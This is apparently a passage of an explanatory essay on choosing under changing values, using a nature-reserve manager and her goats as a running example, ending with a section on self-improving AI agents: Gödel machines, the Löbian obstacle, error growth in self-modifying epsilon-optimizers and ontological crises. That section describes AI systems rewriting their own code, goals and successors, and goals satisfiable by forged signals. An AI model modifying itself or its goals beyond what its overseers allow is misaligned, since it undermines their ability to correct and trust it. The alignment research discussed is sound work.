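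If the manager gives weight *w* to her later self and 1 − *w* to her present self, shooting the goats is worth 10 − 8*w*, caring for them is worth 4 + 5*w* and limiting births is worth 7. These are the previous section's formulas with *w* in place of *p*, the probability that welfare is her real goal, so the thresholds are the same. But *w* measures how much consideration she gives to her later self, and learning more about her goals need not change it.

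The difference affects whether she should pay the contractor. Suppose her only choice on Monday is whether to lock in the shooting, and both *p* and *w* are 0.3. Locking it in is worth 10 − 2.4 − 1 = 6.6 in both cases. If 0.3 is a probability and she will learn her real goal by Tuesday, she should not pay, because she will choose correctly whichever goal she has, and leaving the choice open is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. If 0.3 is the weight on a later self who will certainly keep the goats, she should pay, because leaving the choice open is worth only 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. With a later self like this, she should pay whenever *w* is below 5/13, or about 0.38.

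The theory also explains why Aneri need not join the police. Suppose her present self scores conservation work at 7 and police work at 4, and her later self would score police work at 7.5 if she joined. Conservation would leave her values unchanged, so it scores 7 whatever the weights. If *w* is the weight she gives her later self, police work scores 4(1 − *w*) + 7.5*w*, which exceeds 7 only if *w* is above 6/7 (about 0.86). With a weight that high, she would be close to ignoring what she values now.

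### Comparing selves and setting the weights

As with value uncertainty, the weights mean little until the utilities are on a common scale. Pettigrew examines several ways to match the scales, including the 0-to-1 rescaling from the previous section. One could also look for outcomes whose value to the manager stays constant, such as avoiding a broken leg, and measure both concerns against them. This works only if she will mind a broken leg equally on both days, and she can't establish that from each self's preferences alone.

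Another difficulty arises if an action changes how long a person lives. *Aggregating utility across time* considers adding up the utility of each stage of a life. A life of eleven stages worth 1 each then ranks above a life with one stage worth 10. But if we subtract 2 from every stage's score, the totals become −11 and 8, and the shorter life ranks higher. Averaging the stages avoids this reversal, but it implies that it is better to follow six stages worth 10 each with one miserable stage worth −5 than with three passable stages worth 3 each.

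*Aggregating utility across time* concludes that an agent should act on her present preferences about whole lives and treat her later self as she would another agent. On that view, the manager should pay the contractor. Pettigrew's selves also judge whole outcomes, so he isn't committed to adding up separate stages. But he must still specify what happens to the weights when an action adds or removes a self.

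According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew follows Parfit's idea of psychological connections and gives more weight to selves that resemble the present one. This protects a person from becoming alienated from her values, or dropping them as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. It gives Aneri a reason not to join the police and Fernando a reason to commit the money to charity. But if less similar selves always count for less, a person may never choose anything that would change her much. In the post for Oxford University Press, Pettigrew calls this parochialism and finds it unwelcome, since many other ways of valuing things are reasonable.

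Past selves raise a different problem. Parfit imagines that he has worked and donated money for fifty years to save Venice, and then loses interest. If past desires counted as much as present ones of the same strength and duration, he might have to keep donating to save a city he no longer cares about and never will again. According to Burri, Pettigrew thinks we should give weight to past selves when we justly benefit from their sacrifices. Suppose the manager has her job because her younger self gave up a better-paid career to protect rare plants. After she stopped caring about the plants, she would still owe that self some consideration, much as she might owe a benefactor.

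Burri's main objection is that the theory gives people little practical guidance. Its rational part restricts the weights only by requiring them to sum to 1, so it can recommend that Fernando give to charity or that he refuse. For the manager, different weights can favour any of the three main options, and the theory rules out only doing nothing, which both selves rank last.

The advice about similarity offers more guidance but may give the wrong answer. In the published book, Fernando's later self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. Similarity favours the portraits, although the later self's values seem morally better. Pettigrew could count moral quality as another reason to give a self more weight. But then the theory could support almost any verdict,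 and the person would have to decide which reasons matter without its help. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Choices that create the self who judges them

The manager's goals change on Tuesday whatever she does, but some decisions determine who a person will become. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices such as emigrating, changing career or having a child "big decisions". Many of them are personally transformative in L. A. Paul's sense, and they can also teach a person what an experience is like, which she could not have known beforehand.

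Paul argues that a person facing such a choice can't supply the utilities that decision theory asks for. One reply is that she can average over the utilities she might come to have, weighted by probability, as under value uncertainty. But she may have to take the probabilities from other people's experience, and Paul thinks that if she relies on that evidence, she is not really making the choice her own. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

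Probabilities also don't determine which later self should judge the choice. Bricker pointed out in 1980 that a theory of prudence can't just tell a person to satisfy her preferences over her whole life, because what she does partly determines what those preferences are. The theory has to compare the possible sets of preferences and how well her life would satisfy each one. Cheragh, for example, can't decide whether to write her novel by asking which choice she would regret, because she would regret either one.

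In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She now strongly prefers to wait, but if she conceived now, she would come to love that child and prefer having had it to having had any other. This doesn't seem to be a good reason to conceive now. If she waits, she will probably love the other child just as much, so the prospect of being glad of her choice gives her no reason to favour either option. She has to decide on other grounds, such as the risk of cancer.

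### Acting for values one only partly grasps

Some people try to acquire new values before they fully understand them. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) calls this aspiration. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person develops a desire that her existing values already support. For instance, someone who wants to be healthy may join a gym hoping she will come to enjoy exercise. Aspiration also differs from being transformed by an event, because the aspirant works at the change.

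Suppose the manager suspects that her colleague, who knows each goat by name, can see something about the animals that she is missing. She spends her weekends with the herd and, though often bored, keeps trying to pay attention the way her colleague does. Callard calls this kind of reason for acting "proleptic". Part of it, such as her respect for her colleague, makes sense to her now, but the rest will be fully clear only to the person she is trying to become.

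Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If the manager's new value follows from values she already has, she hasn't created a new self, because that self was already implicit in the old one. If the new value has no rational connection to her old ones, the change may happen to her, but she doesn't bring it about. She can't avoid the dilemma by approving of the new value, because she can approve of it only on the basis of values she has. She also can't avoid it by concluding that she would be more coherent if she cared about goats, because a person can judge that she ought to value something and still not value it.

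Callard's solution reverses the usual order of authority by letting the later self set the standard. The present self succeeds or fails according to how well she comes to understand and share the later self's values. The manager's present desires and ideas can still cause everything she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. But we can judge how well she does it only by the value she is trying to acquire.

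This explains how a person can rationally work towards a value that her current goals don't support. The weighted average doesn't capture this well, because the manager has to know roughly what a later self would want to give it a weight of 0.3, and she is spending her weekends with the goats because she doesn't yet know. Aspiration also differs from value uncertainty, because she may have no hidden concern for the goats to discover.

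But the later self's authority needs some limit. A recruit to a cult may also work hard, feel that she only partly understands, and look up to the person she hopes to become, and if she succeeds, her later self will approve of the whole process. The manager can watch for warning signs, such as a colleague who tells her not to talk to botanists, but she has to judge these signs with the values she has so far. Her partial grasp of the new value also affects what she should do on Monday. Locking in the shooting would leave her no goats to learn from, so if she takes her aspiration seriously, she might instead pay the contractor to stay away, in case she loses patience with the herd before she learns to care about it.

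## When is reflection worth its cost?

While the manager of the nature reserve spends her weekends with the herd, the goats keep eating rare plants. Whether this time is well spent depends on how much reflection can improve her choice and on which goals she uses to measure the improvement. If reflection doesn't change her goals, decision theory gives a fairly complete answer.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

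Suppose the manager has ten rare orchids to plant and wants as many as possible to survive. On the north slope, all ten will survive if the soil contains a certain fungus, and none will survive if it doesn't. The probability that it does is 0.6. On the south slope, five will survive either way. If she chooses now, she should plant them on the north slope, where she can expect 6 survivors. If she runs a free soil test first, she will use the north slope if she finds the fungus and the south slope if she doesn't, so she can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 survivors.

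In general, for possible actions *a* and possible pieces of evidence *e*,

value of choosing now = the maximum over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*)

value of looking first = Σ P(*e*) × the maximum over *a* of EU(*a* given *e*).

An agent who looks at the evidence before choosing can pick a different action for each possible result, instead of a single action for all of them. She could still respond to every result with the action she would have chosen without looking, so looking can't lower her expected utility. Looking raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will give her reason to choose differently.

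In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms extends the theorem to changes of belief that come from thinking alone. He requires only that the agent's expectations about her later beliefs satisfy a version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. For example, an hour's thought might be equally likely to raise the manager's confidence in the fungus to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. In the first case she would plant on the north slope and expect 9 survivors, and in the second she would plant on the south slope and expect 5. The average is 7, which is still better than 6.

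The theorem has conditions that are easy to overlook, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. One condition is that gathering the evidence must not take away options the agent needs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also expect to interpret the evidence correctly, unlike a prisoner who knows that a worm in his brain will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Finally, she must expect to choose well afterwards. A compulsive loser, who picks the worst option once he learns the truth, has a good reason to stay ignorant.

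Free information can also do harm when other people react to an agent having it. The theorem also fails for evidential decision theorists, who judge an action partly by what it is evidence of. In one of Skyrms's cases, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if the prediction was that the agent would take just that box and leave a visible thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist will refuse a free look inside, because she knows that after looking she would take the thousand dollars too, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

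Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under existing plausible decision theories for such agents. So if the manager has no definite view of how much animal welfare matters to her, she can't assume that a free survey is worth having.

### Splitting an option into finer ones

London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem about value refinement, their term for an agent thinking more carefully about her options and what she values in them. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first they think they can only divide the orange or fight over it. When they consider the ways to divide it, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so both can have everything they want.

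In the model, an agent splits a coarse option *A* into two finer ones. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give them after thinking, and let *m* be the probability that she would carry out *A* in the first way if she did it. She doesn't know these numbers yet, but under the refinement reflection principle from an earlier section, her present valuation must equal the average she expects:

present value of *A* = expected value of [*m* × *u*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *u*₂].

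After splitting the option, she can choose the better version, which is worth the larger of *u*₁ and *u*₂. If these differ, the larger is greater than any average that gives some weight to both. So if *A* is the best option she has, and she thinks the two versions might differ in value, she can expect to gain by splitting it.

Suppose the manager can afford one fence, and building it is her best option. She expects further thought to show that one of two routes is worth 8 and the other 4, but she doesn't know which. If she builds without thinking further, she is equally likely to use either route, so the fence's expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. If she thinks first, she will choose the better route and gain 8 − 6 = 2.

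Under Good's theorem, the gain from evidence can be zero, because the evidence may be irrelevant to the agent's choice. Refinement has a strictly positive expected value because the agent divides the option she was about to take, so any difference between the parts gives her a better way of taking it. This result also depends on the reflection principle. If the manager valued the fence at 6 but expected the two routes to be worth 5 and 3, thinking would seem to leave her a point worse off. Under the principle, she should already value the fence at 4.

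Refinement can sometimes remove the need to weigh one goal against another. Suppose the manager cares about both species and welfare, and divides "remove the goats" into shooting them and moving them to a farm. If moving them would protect the plants as well as shooting would, and suit the goats better than staying on the reserve, she can choose it without deciding how much each concern matters or putting the two on a common scale. London and Mohseni prove that an agent has some chance of finding such an option as long as her expectations don't rule it out. But the chance may be small, and the manager may not find a farm to take the goats.

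They also consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player refines an option, the players' expected total payoff in their best equilibrium rises above zero, provided the players don't believe the game must stay one of pure conflict. (In an equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing only their own strategy.) The theorem covers only the total, so it does not guarantee that the player who refines the option will be better off.

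### When to stop refining

If refinement takes no time or effort, each further round that meets the theorem's conditions raises the agent's expected utility. But thinking takes both, so London and Mohseni consider an agent who loses a fixed amount of utility in each round, while the expected gain shrinks towards zero with each round. She should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least as large as the loss.

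For example, suppose three successive rounds of refinement would add 2, 1 and 0.5 to the value of the manager's best option, but each round also loses her 0.8. Her net gain is 1.2 from the first round and 0.2 from the second, but a third would leave her 0.3 worse off. She therefore refines twice and gains 1.4 in total.

The rule can go wrong if the gains don't shrink. Suppose the first round would add only 0.5 but would make possible a second that adds 3. An agent who compared each round's gain with its cost would stop before the first round and miss a net gain of 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9. Getting to know the herd could be like this, because the manager may learn almost nothing until she can tell the goats apart and a good deal after that.

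### Reflection that may change her goals

London and Mohseni exclude changes in preference, so their advice to "refine, then maximize" doesn't cover reflection that an agent expects will change what she wants for its own sake.

Suppose the manager can shoot the goats today, which scores 10 by her current goals, or watch them for a month first. She expects the month to suggest a better plan, such as using the goats to clear brambles before she shoots them. This plan would score 14 by her current goals. But there is a probability *q* that the month will leave her caring only about the welfare of individual animals. She would then keep the goats, which scores 4 by her current goals. By those goals,

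value of reflecting = 14(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 14 − 10*q*

value of acting now = 10.

Reflecting is better only if *q* is below 0.4. Above that, the manager is in much the same position as the compulsive loser, because she expects to learn something useful and then choose badly by her present standard.

She could instead judge both options by the goals she would have at the end of the month. If her goals stay the same, the new plan scores 14 and shooting the goats today scores 10. If they change, keeping the goats scores 9 and having shot them scores 2. Reflecting scores higher in both cases, so it is the better option whatever the value of *q*.

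| *q* | Reflect, by current goals | Act now, by current goals | Reflect, by the goals she ends with | Act now, by the goals she would have ended with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 5.2 |

The averages in the last two columns assume a common scale for the two goals. The verdict in favour of reflection doesn't need that assumption, because it rests on comparing 14 with 10 for species and 9 with 2 for welfare. When *q* is 0.6, the manager's beliefs about the facts and probabilities are the same whichever standard she uses, so whether she should reflect depends entirely on the standard.

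But the calculation would also favor a pill that made the manager care only about welfare, again by 9 to 2. It therefore gives her a reason to reflect only if she has some other reason to give the goals she would reach by reflection authority.

The result is different if we judge her choice by the goals she will later have, rather than those she would have after reflection. If she shoots the goats today, she will never reflect, so she will keep her present goals and score 10 by them. If she reflects, she will score 14 or 9 by whichever goals she then has. If the scores are on a common scale, this favours reflecting when *q* is below 0.8.

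An agent that aims to act on its reflected goals doesn't always have reason to reflect first, either. If the manager were certain that a month of reflection would change her goals, she might do better to keep the goats today, as the imaginary adviser in an earlier section could recommend.

She may also be unsure whether a change would reveal what she wants or replace it. Let *d* be the probability that a change, if it happens, would be a discovery. Compared with shooting the goats today, reflecting gains her 4 if her goals stay the same, gains her 7 if she discovers that she cares about welfare, and loses her 6 if the month merely replaces her goals. Her expected gain is

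4(1 − *q*) + *q*[7*d* − 6(1 − *d*)] = 4 − 10*q* + 13*qd*.

When *q* is 0.6, she should reflect if *d* is above about 0.26. If *d* is above 6/13 (about 0.46), she should reflect no matter how likely the change is. So she doesn't have to be sure that reflection would reveal her real goals, though these thresholds depend on the common scale.

A manager who wants to follow her current goals can also insure herself. Suppose the contractor from the previous section will, for a fee of 1, shoot the goats at the end of the month whatever she says by then. If her goals stay the same, she will use the goats to clear the brambles first and score 13 after the fee. If her goals change, the goats will still be shot and she will score 9 by her current goals. Reflecting with this insurance is therefore worth 13 − 4*q*, which makes it her best option by her current goals when *q* is between 1/6 and 3/4. But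 if her goals change, the result will score 1 by her new goals, when she could have had 9 by keeping the goats. The insurance gives her a reason to reflect, but it also prevents her from acting on her new goals, which she may come to see as the most important result of reflecting.

### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

The stopping rule assumes that the agent knows how much she is likely to gain from another round of thinking. Working this out also takes thought, and she can ask whether that thought is worth the effort, and so on. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes a general form of the problem. We make every decision by some method, and choosing the method is another decision, for which we also need a method. In daily life we stop at some point, and we need to explain why it is rational to stop there.

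Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two replies to the regress. One is to weaken the norms of rationality, so that they require less of an agent with limited time and ability. The other is to judge an action by whether the deliberation behind it was rational. On this second view, if the manager was sensible to allow herself a month, she can act rationally at the end of it even if a second month would have changed her mind. But we can still ask why a month was sensible, so this reply needs an account of good deliberation that does not restart the regress.

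An agent can't settle whether reflection is worthwhile by judging each step separately. Skyrms points out that if there were always more free information and an agent always waited for it, she would never act. Good's theorem seems to recommend waiting at each step, but it assumes that she chooses after seeing the evidence, and under this policy she never chooses. The same would be true of an agent who could go on refining her options for free. Skyrms concludes that she should compare whole strategies for deliberating, including deciding now.

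The chance that a strategy will never produce a decision counts against it. Doing nothing about the goats scores 2 for species and shooting them scores 10, so a 10% chance that the manager will put off deciding until winter lowers the expected score by 0.8 under her current goals. An agent can avoid this loss by setting a time limit and choosing in advance what to do if she is still undecided when it runs out.

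Some deliberation would never end without a limit. Skyrms imagines a demon who is good at predicting your choices and has put money under whichever of two boxes she predicted you would not choose. She put $1,000 there if it is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. Leaning towards either box gives you evidence that the money is under the other. If you can't settle the matter by tossing a coin, you may do better to take a box at once. An agent whose guilt makes her switch between species and welfare every month has a similar reason to set herself a deadline.

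In ordinary cases, the regress is probably less troubling than it looks. The manager can roughly compare shooting the goats today, deciding in a month and deciding in a year. If two of these seem about equally good, she has little to gain by working out which is slightly better. But the stakes may not shrink when she is thinking about her goals. She might ask which goals, current or reflected, should determine whether she reflects, and when *q* is 0.6, switching from one to the other reverses the verdict. A time limit would stop her deliberating, but she would still need to answer this question to choose the limit.

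### Choices she can and cannot undo

Because shooting the goats is irreversible, it may seem safer for the manager to take a reversible step while she thinks, such as giving them contraceptives for a year. If she then shoots them, she will score 9 for species, since a few plants will have died out. If she keeps them, she will score 8 for welfare.

First suppose that she is unsure which of the two goals is really hers, but will find out during the year. If *p* is again the probability that her real goal is welfare, waiting is worth 9(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 9 − *p*, shooting the goats now is worth 10 − 8*p*, and committing to keep them is worth 4 + 5*p*. She should therefore wait if *p* is between 1/7 and 5/6.

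Now suppose that her goal is definitely to protect species, but that it might change during the year. Judged by her current goal, shooting the goats now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 9 if she keeps that goal and perhaps 4 if she loses it. Waiting is therefore worse, however unlikely the change is. If she chooses an option that she can reverse, her later self can reverse it too, which is an advantage only if she trusts that self's reasons.

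Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If the last plant of some species dies while the manager is thinking, she can't bring it back. Reflection can be hard to undo too, because once she knows each goat by name, she may never again see the herd as a mere pest. As a smaller step, she could ask someone who shares her present goals to watch the goats and look for a better plan. This is safer than going herself if she judges by her current goals, but judged by her reflected goals, it may keep her from learning what she most needs to know.

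### When to settle on a goal

People need goals to live by before they finish reflecting, if they ever do. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* asks when someone should stop treating her values as open and form convictions, meaning opinions she protects against change. Gloor is especially interested in convictions about life goals, the aims around which people organise their lives.

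Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment and a strategy for using it. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, where a person can run simulations of her own life to learn, for example, what she would value if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. She can follow a conservative strategy and protect many of her present convictions, or follow an open-minded one and try to learn as much as possible before she commits to anything. Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people.

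Even an open-minded person must eventually become less open to changing her values, or her reflection will never produce a result. If there were a single correct set of values, she should commit to it once she could see what it was, but Gloor doubts that there is one. He thinks people can define an idea like "doing good impartially" precisely in several defensible ways, just as one person may train for a marathon runner's fitness and another for a sprinter's. If so, no single time to commit is right for everyone.

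Gloor argues that waiting isn't automatically wiser, because a person needs some convictions to set up her reflection. If she reflects alone, she may become lonely, and if she brings friends, their values will influence hers. Because the outside world is paused while she reflects, she may lose the sense of urgency that leads people to devote their lives to fighting poverty or disease. Gloor asks why, if she can decide how to reflect before she starts, she can't settle some of her values then too. He adds that her intuitions about familiar moral questions may be more reliable than her intuitions about how to design a series of simulated lives.

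A reflection procedure also has dangers. Some arguments and experiences may persuade people only because they exploit quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more. Someone might also try a simulated pleasure as an experiment and emerge centuries later, having forgotten most of her ideals. A manager who faced such dangers should raise her estimate of *q* and lower her estimate of *d*. But as Gloor admits, people's fallibility is a reason both for and against reflection, since someone who would make mistakes in the retreat may be making one now.

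How much a person risks by staying open-minded depends on whether she already has a conviction. If she sees several defensible goals and choosing any of them would feel arbitrary, she loses nothing by reflecting further, and she might find that one of them is correct. But if she is already devoted to one of them, she would have to give it up to become open-minded again. Gloor considers this loss as bad as failing to find the moral truth, if there is one. In the manager's case, the 10 points for shooting the goats today are at risk only if she is already committed to protecting species.

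Gloor lists good and bad reasons for putting off forming convictions and for forming them early. A bad reason to wait is that everything feels a bit arbitrary, because that feeling may never go away unless one gets into the habit of forming views. A better reason is that one has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or suspects that one's picture of the options is badly incomplete. A bad reason to form convictions early is that a rational agent must have a precise utility function. A better reason is that one can't help having a conviction and understands the alternatives well enough to present them as their supporters would.

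He also accepts that someone has a reason to settle early if she does not trust herself to resist unwanted changes during reflection. This reason is less convincing on its own, because a fanatic could give it for refusing to read anything that might moderate his views. It is more persuasive from someone who understands the alternatives. A person can also settle some questions and leave others open. The manager might decide now never to let an animal suffer for no benefit, but leave open how much suffering she would accept to save a rare plant.

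One reader objected that it can't be safe to form moral convictions while one is still confused about matters such as the nature of consciousness, especially if technology may one day make people much better at thinking about them. The reader also wondered how a conviction could survive a persuasive argument against it unless its holder avoided hearing or considering such arguments. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that someone with a conviction can still occasionally change it through a process she endorses.

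This makes it much safer to form convictions early, but the convictions also give less protection. If the manager endorses listening to her colleague, such a conviction will not stop the colleague from changing the manager's mind about the goats. It protects her only from influences she already distrusts, such as pressure from donors. She still has to decide whether a month with the herd is one of those influences.

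## Should an agent improve itself if that may change its goals?

A month with the herd would not make the reserve manager much cleverer, so she can roughly imagine how she would think at the end of it. But if a drug could make her reason far better than anyone alive, she could not work out beforehand what she would conclude after taking it, because if she could, she would not need the drug. A program that rewrites its own code or builds a successor is in the same position, because it has to rely on a reasoner whose conclusions it can't check in advance.

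A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that the grandmaster will beat her, because she knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. An agent that improves itself needs similar grounds for confidence in its successor, whose actions it may not be able to predict in detail. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem, which they call Vingean reflection. The previous section weighed the benefits of reflection against *q*, the probability that it would change the agent's goals. Much of the difficulty with self-improvement is estimating *q*.

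### The Gödel machine

An agent could refuse to change itself until it has a proof that the change is good. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that works this way and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with one routine that acts in the world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. It then proceeds as follows:

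1. The search routine tries out short programs that propose rewrites and generate proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search routine.

While the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so it doesn't automatically accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose its present code is worth 10, and it has found a rewrite worth 11. If further searching has an even chance of producing a rewrite worth 14, leaving the code alone is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, so the machine should wait. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes has higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative.

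The machine only has to prove which choice is better, so it doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. It might easily prove that doubling the speed of a routine it will use all its life saves more time than the rewrite takes. If it will last a hundred years, it might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. If it earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the search routine.

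The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It therefore protects its goals for the same reason Gandhi does, but with a stricter standard of evidence.

The machine must pass over improvements that it can't prove to be improvements. Some can't be proved from its axioms, since Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Others would take more time or memory to prove than the machine has. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt a faster program because it has done well in many tests, and they are usually right to.

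### Löb's theorem and successors that rely on proof

Another difficulty arises when the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe using *T*, a system of axioms and rules. It is considering building a faster successor that will follow the same rule, also using *T*.

1. The agent has to prove in *T* that whatever the successor does will be safe.
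2. It can't list the successor's actions in advance. It knows only that the successor will do *b* if *T* proves that *b* is safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every action *b*, that if *T* proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a system like *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only if it can already prove *P*.
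5. So the agent can complete step 3 for an action only if *T* already proves that this action is safe.

To approve the successor, the agent would have to check every action itself, and a successor limited to actions already checked would hardly be an improvement. The agent depends on *T* for everything it does, but even if *T* is reliable, the agent can't prove this within *T*. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" when it builds successors like itself, as one floor tile is like the next.

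The obstacle does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns rewrites that the machine has proved beneficial, but it may mean that there are few such rewrites. He points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it affects. But if the new code will use proofs to choose those later rewrites, the machine has to prove something about the results of proofs it has not yet seen. A rewrite that computes the same results faster may be easier to justify, and Schmidhuber expects many rewrites to be limited to such speedups.

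One attempt to avoid the obstacle is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor's. If the agent's axioms include "whatever *T* proves is true", it can trust a successor that uses *T*. But that successor can trust only a successor with a still weaker system, and so on. Each generation would have weaker assumptions than the last, so the agent could improve itself this way only a limited number of times.

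Another approach requires the agent only to expect, not prove, that its successor will choose well. This resembles the reflection principle for belief, under which a person treats her later self as an expert. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a research programme on tiling, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification. The programme also aims to explain when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

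A theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent will see no advantage in modifying itself. One condition is that the agent knows its later self will choose the best action. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* covers an agent that may be wrong about its later choices by up to some amount ε (epsilon). Such an agent may see an advantage of up to ε in modifying itself, but no more, provided that the limit on the error applies in every situation a modification might bring about. The advantage disappears only if the agent learns enough to shrink ε towards zero.

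### Small mistakes that grow

An agent that stops requiring proof will sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake in choosing a successor can lead to more. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how bad this could become. They took the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which a perfectly rational agent can modify itself freely without doing worse by its original utility function, and made the agent slightly less than perfectly rational.

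Their "ε-optimizer" may choose an action whose expected total utility is up to ε below the best available. As before, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ is its discount factor. After *t* steps, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

ε / γ^(*t*−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

A loss of δ at step *t* counts as γ^(*t*−1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice. That choice can fall short of the best by at most ε, so γ^(*t*−1) × δ can't exceed ε, and dividing by γ^(*t*−1) gives the formula's limit on δ. Since γ is less than 1, the limit grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches the largest possible loss.

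For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, so an agent can gain at most 10 from any step onwards. At the start, the agent can adopt a series of successors that behave perfectly for 44 steps and then do something worthless forever. By the agent's own discounted calculation, this plan loses less than 0.1. At step 45, however, the successor gives up everything it could still gain under the original goal. An ε-optimizer that can't modify itself doesn't decline in this way, because it must still come within 0.1 of the best choice at step 45.

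Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in an agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by up to ε per step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), no matter when the loss is measured. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate a bad option and underrate a good one at the same time. The following table compares the limits when γ is 0.9.

| Step | Choices up to 0.1 below the best | Utility function off by up to 0.01 per step |
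|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 41 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| 45 and later | 10 | 0.2 |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses successors that are best by that function, so the error stays the same size. The same reasoning applies to slightly wrong beliefs about the environment. With a 0.01 error in its probabilities, the agent loses at most about 1.65 in this example, however often it modifies itself. An agent that discounts the future too heavily doesn't get worse over time either.

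These are worst cases that assume nobody steps in to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would decline this fast. If the agent discounts the future because it really cares that little about step 45, it has lost almost nothing by its current goals, but if its designers added the discount only to make planning easier, the loss is serious. Knowing about its own weakness might not help the agent much, because it could also make mistakes when reasoning about that weakness.

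### Goals whose concepts disappear

Even an agent that made no such mistakes could have trouble keeping its goal. The goal is defined using concepts from the agent's model of the world, and a better model may not contain them. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model includes.

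Suppose the manager wants as many plant species as possible, and a genetic survey reveals that three of her orchid "species" interbreed and blend gradually into one another up the hillside. The new model includes genes, populations and rates of interbreeding, but no line between species. The goats are about to eat all the orchids on the upper slope, where two of the three kinds grow. If she counts groups that can't interbreed with each other, the number of species stays at one, so the goats do no harm. If she counts forms that a botanist can tell apart, the number falls from three to one. Her old goal didn't favour either count, because she had never needed to distinguish them.

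Gandhi could keep his goal by refusing the pill, but the manager could keep hers in its old form only by ignoring the survey, which would make her worse at predicting which orchids will survive. If she uses the new model, she has to reinterpret her goal.

De Blanc proposed matching the states of the two models by how they respond to the agent's actions. If a new state behaves like a mixture of old ones, its utility is the weighted average of theirs. For example, if the hillside in the new model corresponds 70% to the old state "three species", worth 3, and 30% to "one species", worth 1, its utility is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. This gives the manager an answer, but it assumes that what she cared about can be recovered from how things respond to her actions. Two herds might respond the same way to fences and fodder even though only one is in pain.

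The manager could instead treat the two counts as candidate goals, as she would under value uncertainty. But if her old goal doesn't determine which count to use, she has to extend the goal herself, and an improved self might extend it in a way she would now reject.

An agent whose goal concerns only the signals it receives could avoid the problem, since the signals stay the same when it changes its model of what causes them. But if the manager had such a goal, a forged survey could satisfy her just as much as living plants would.

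### Would a cautious agent decline to improve?

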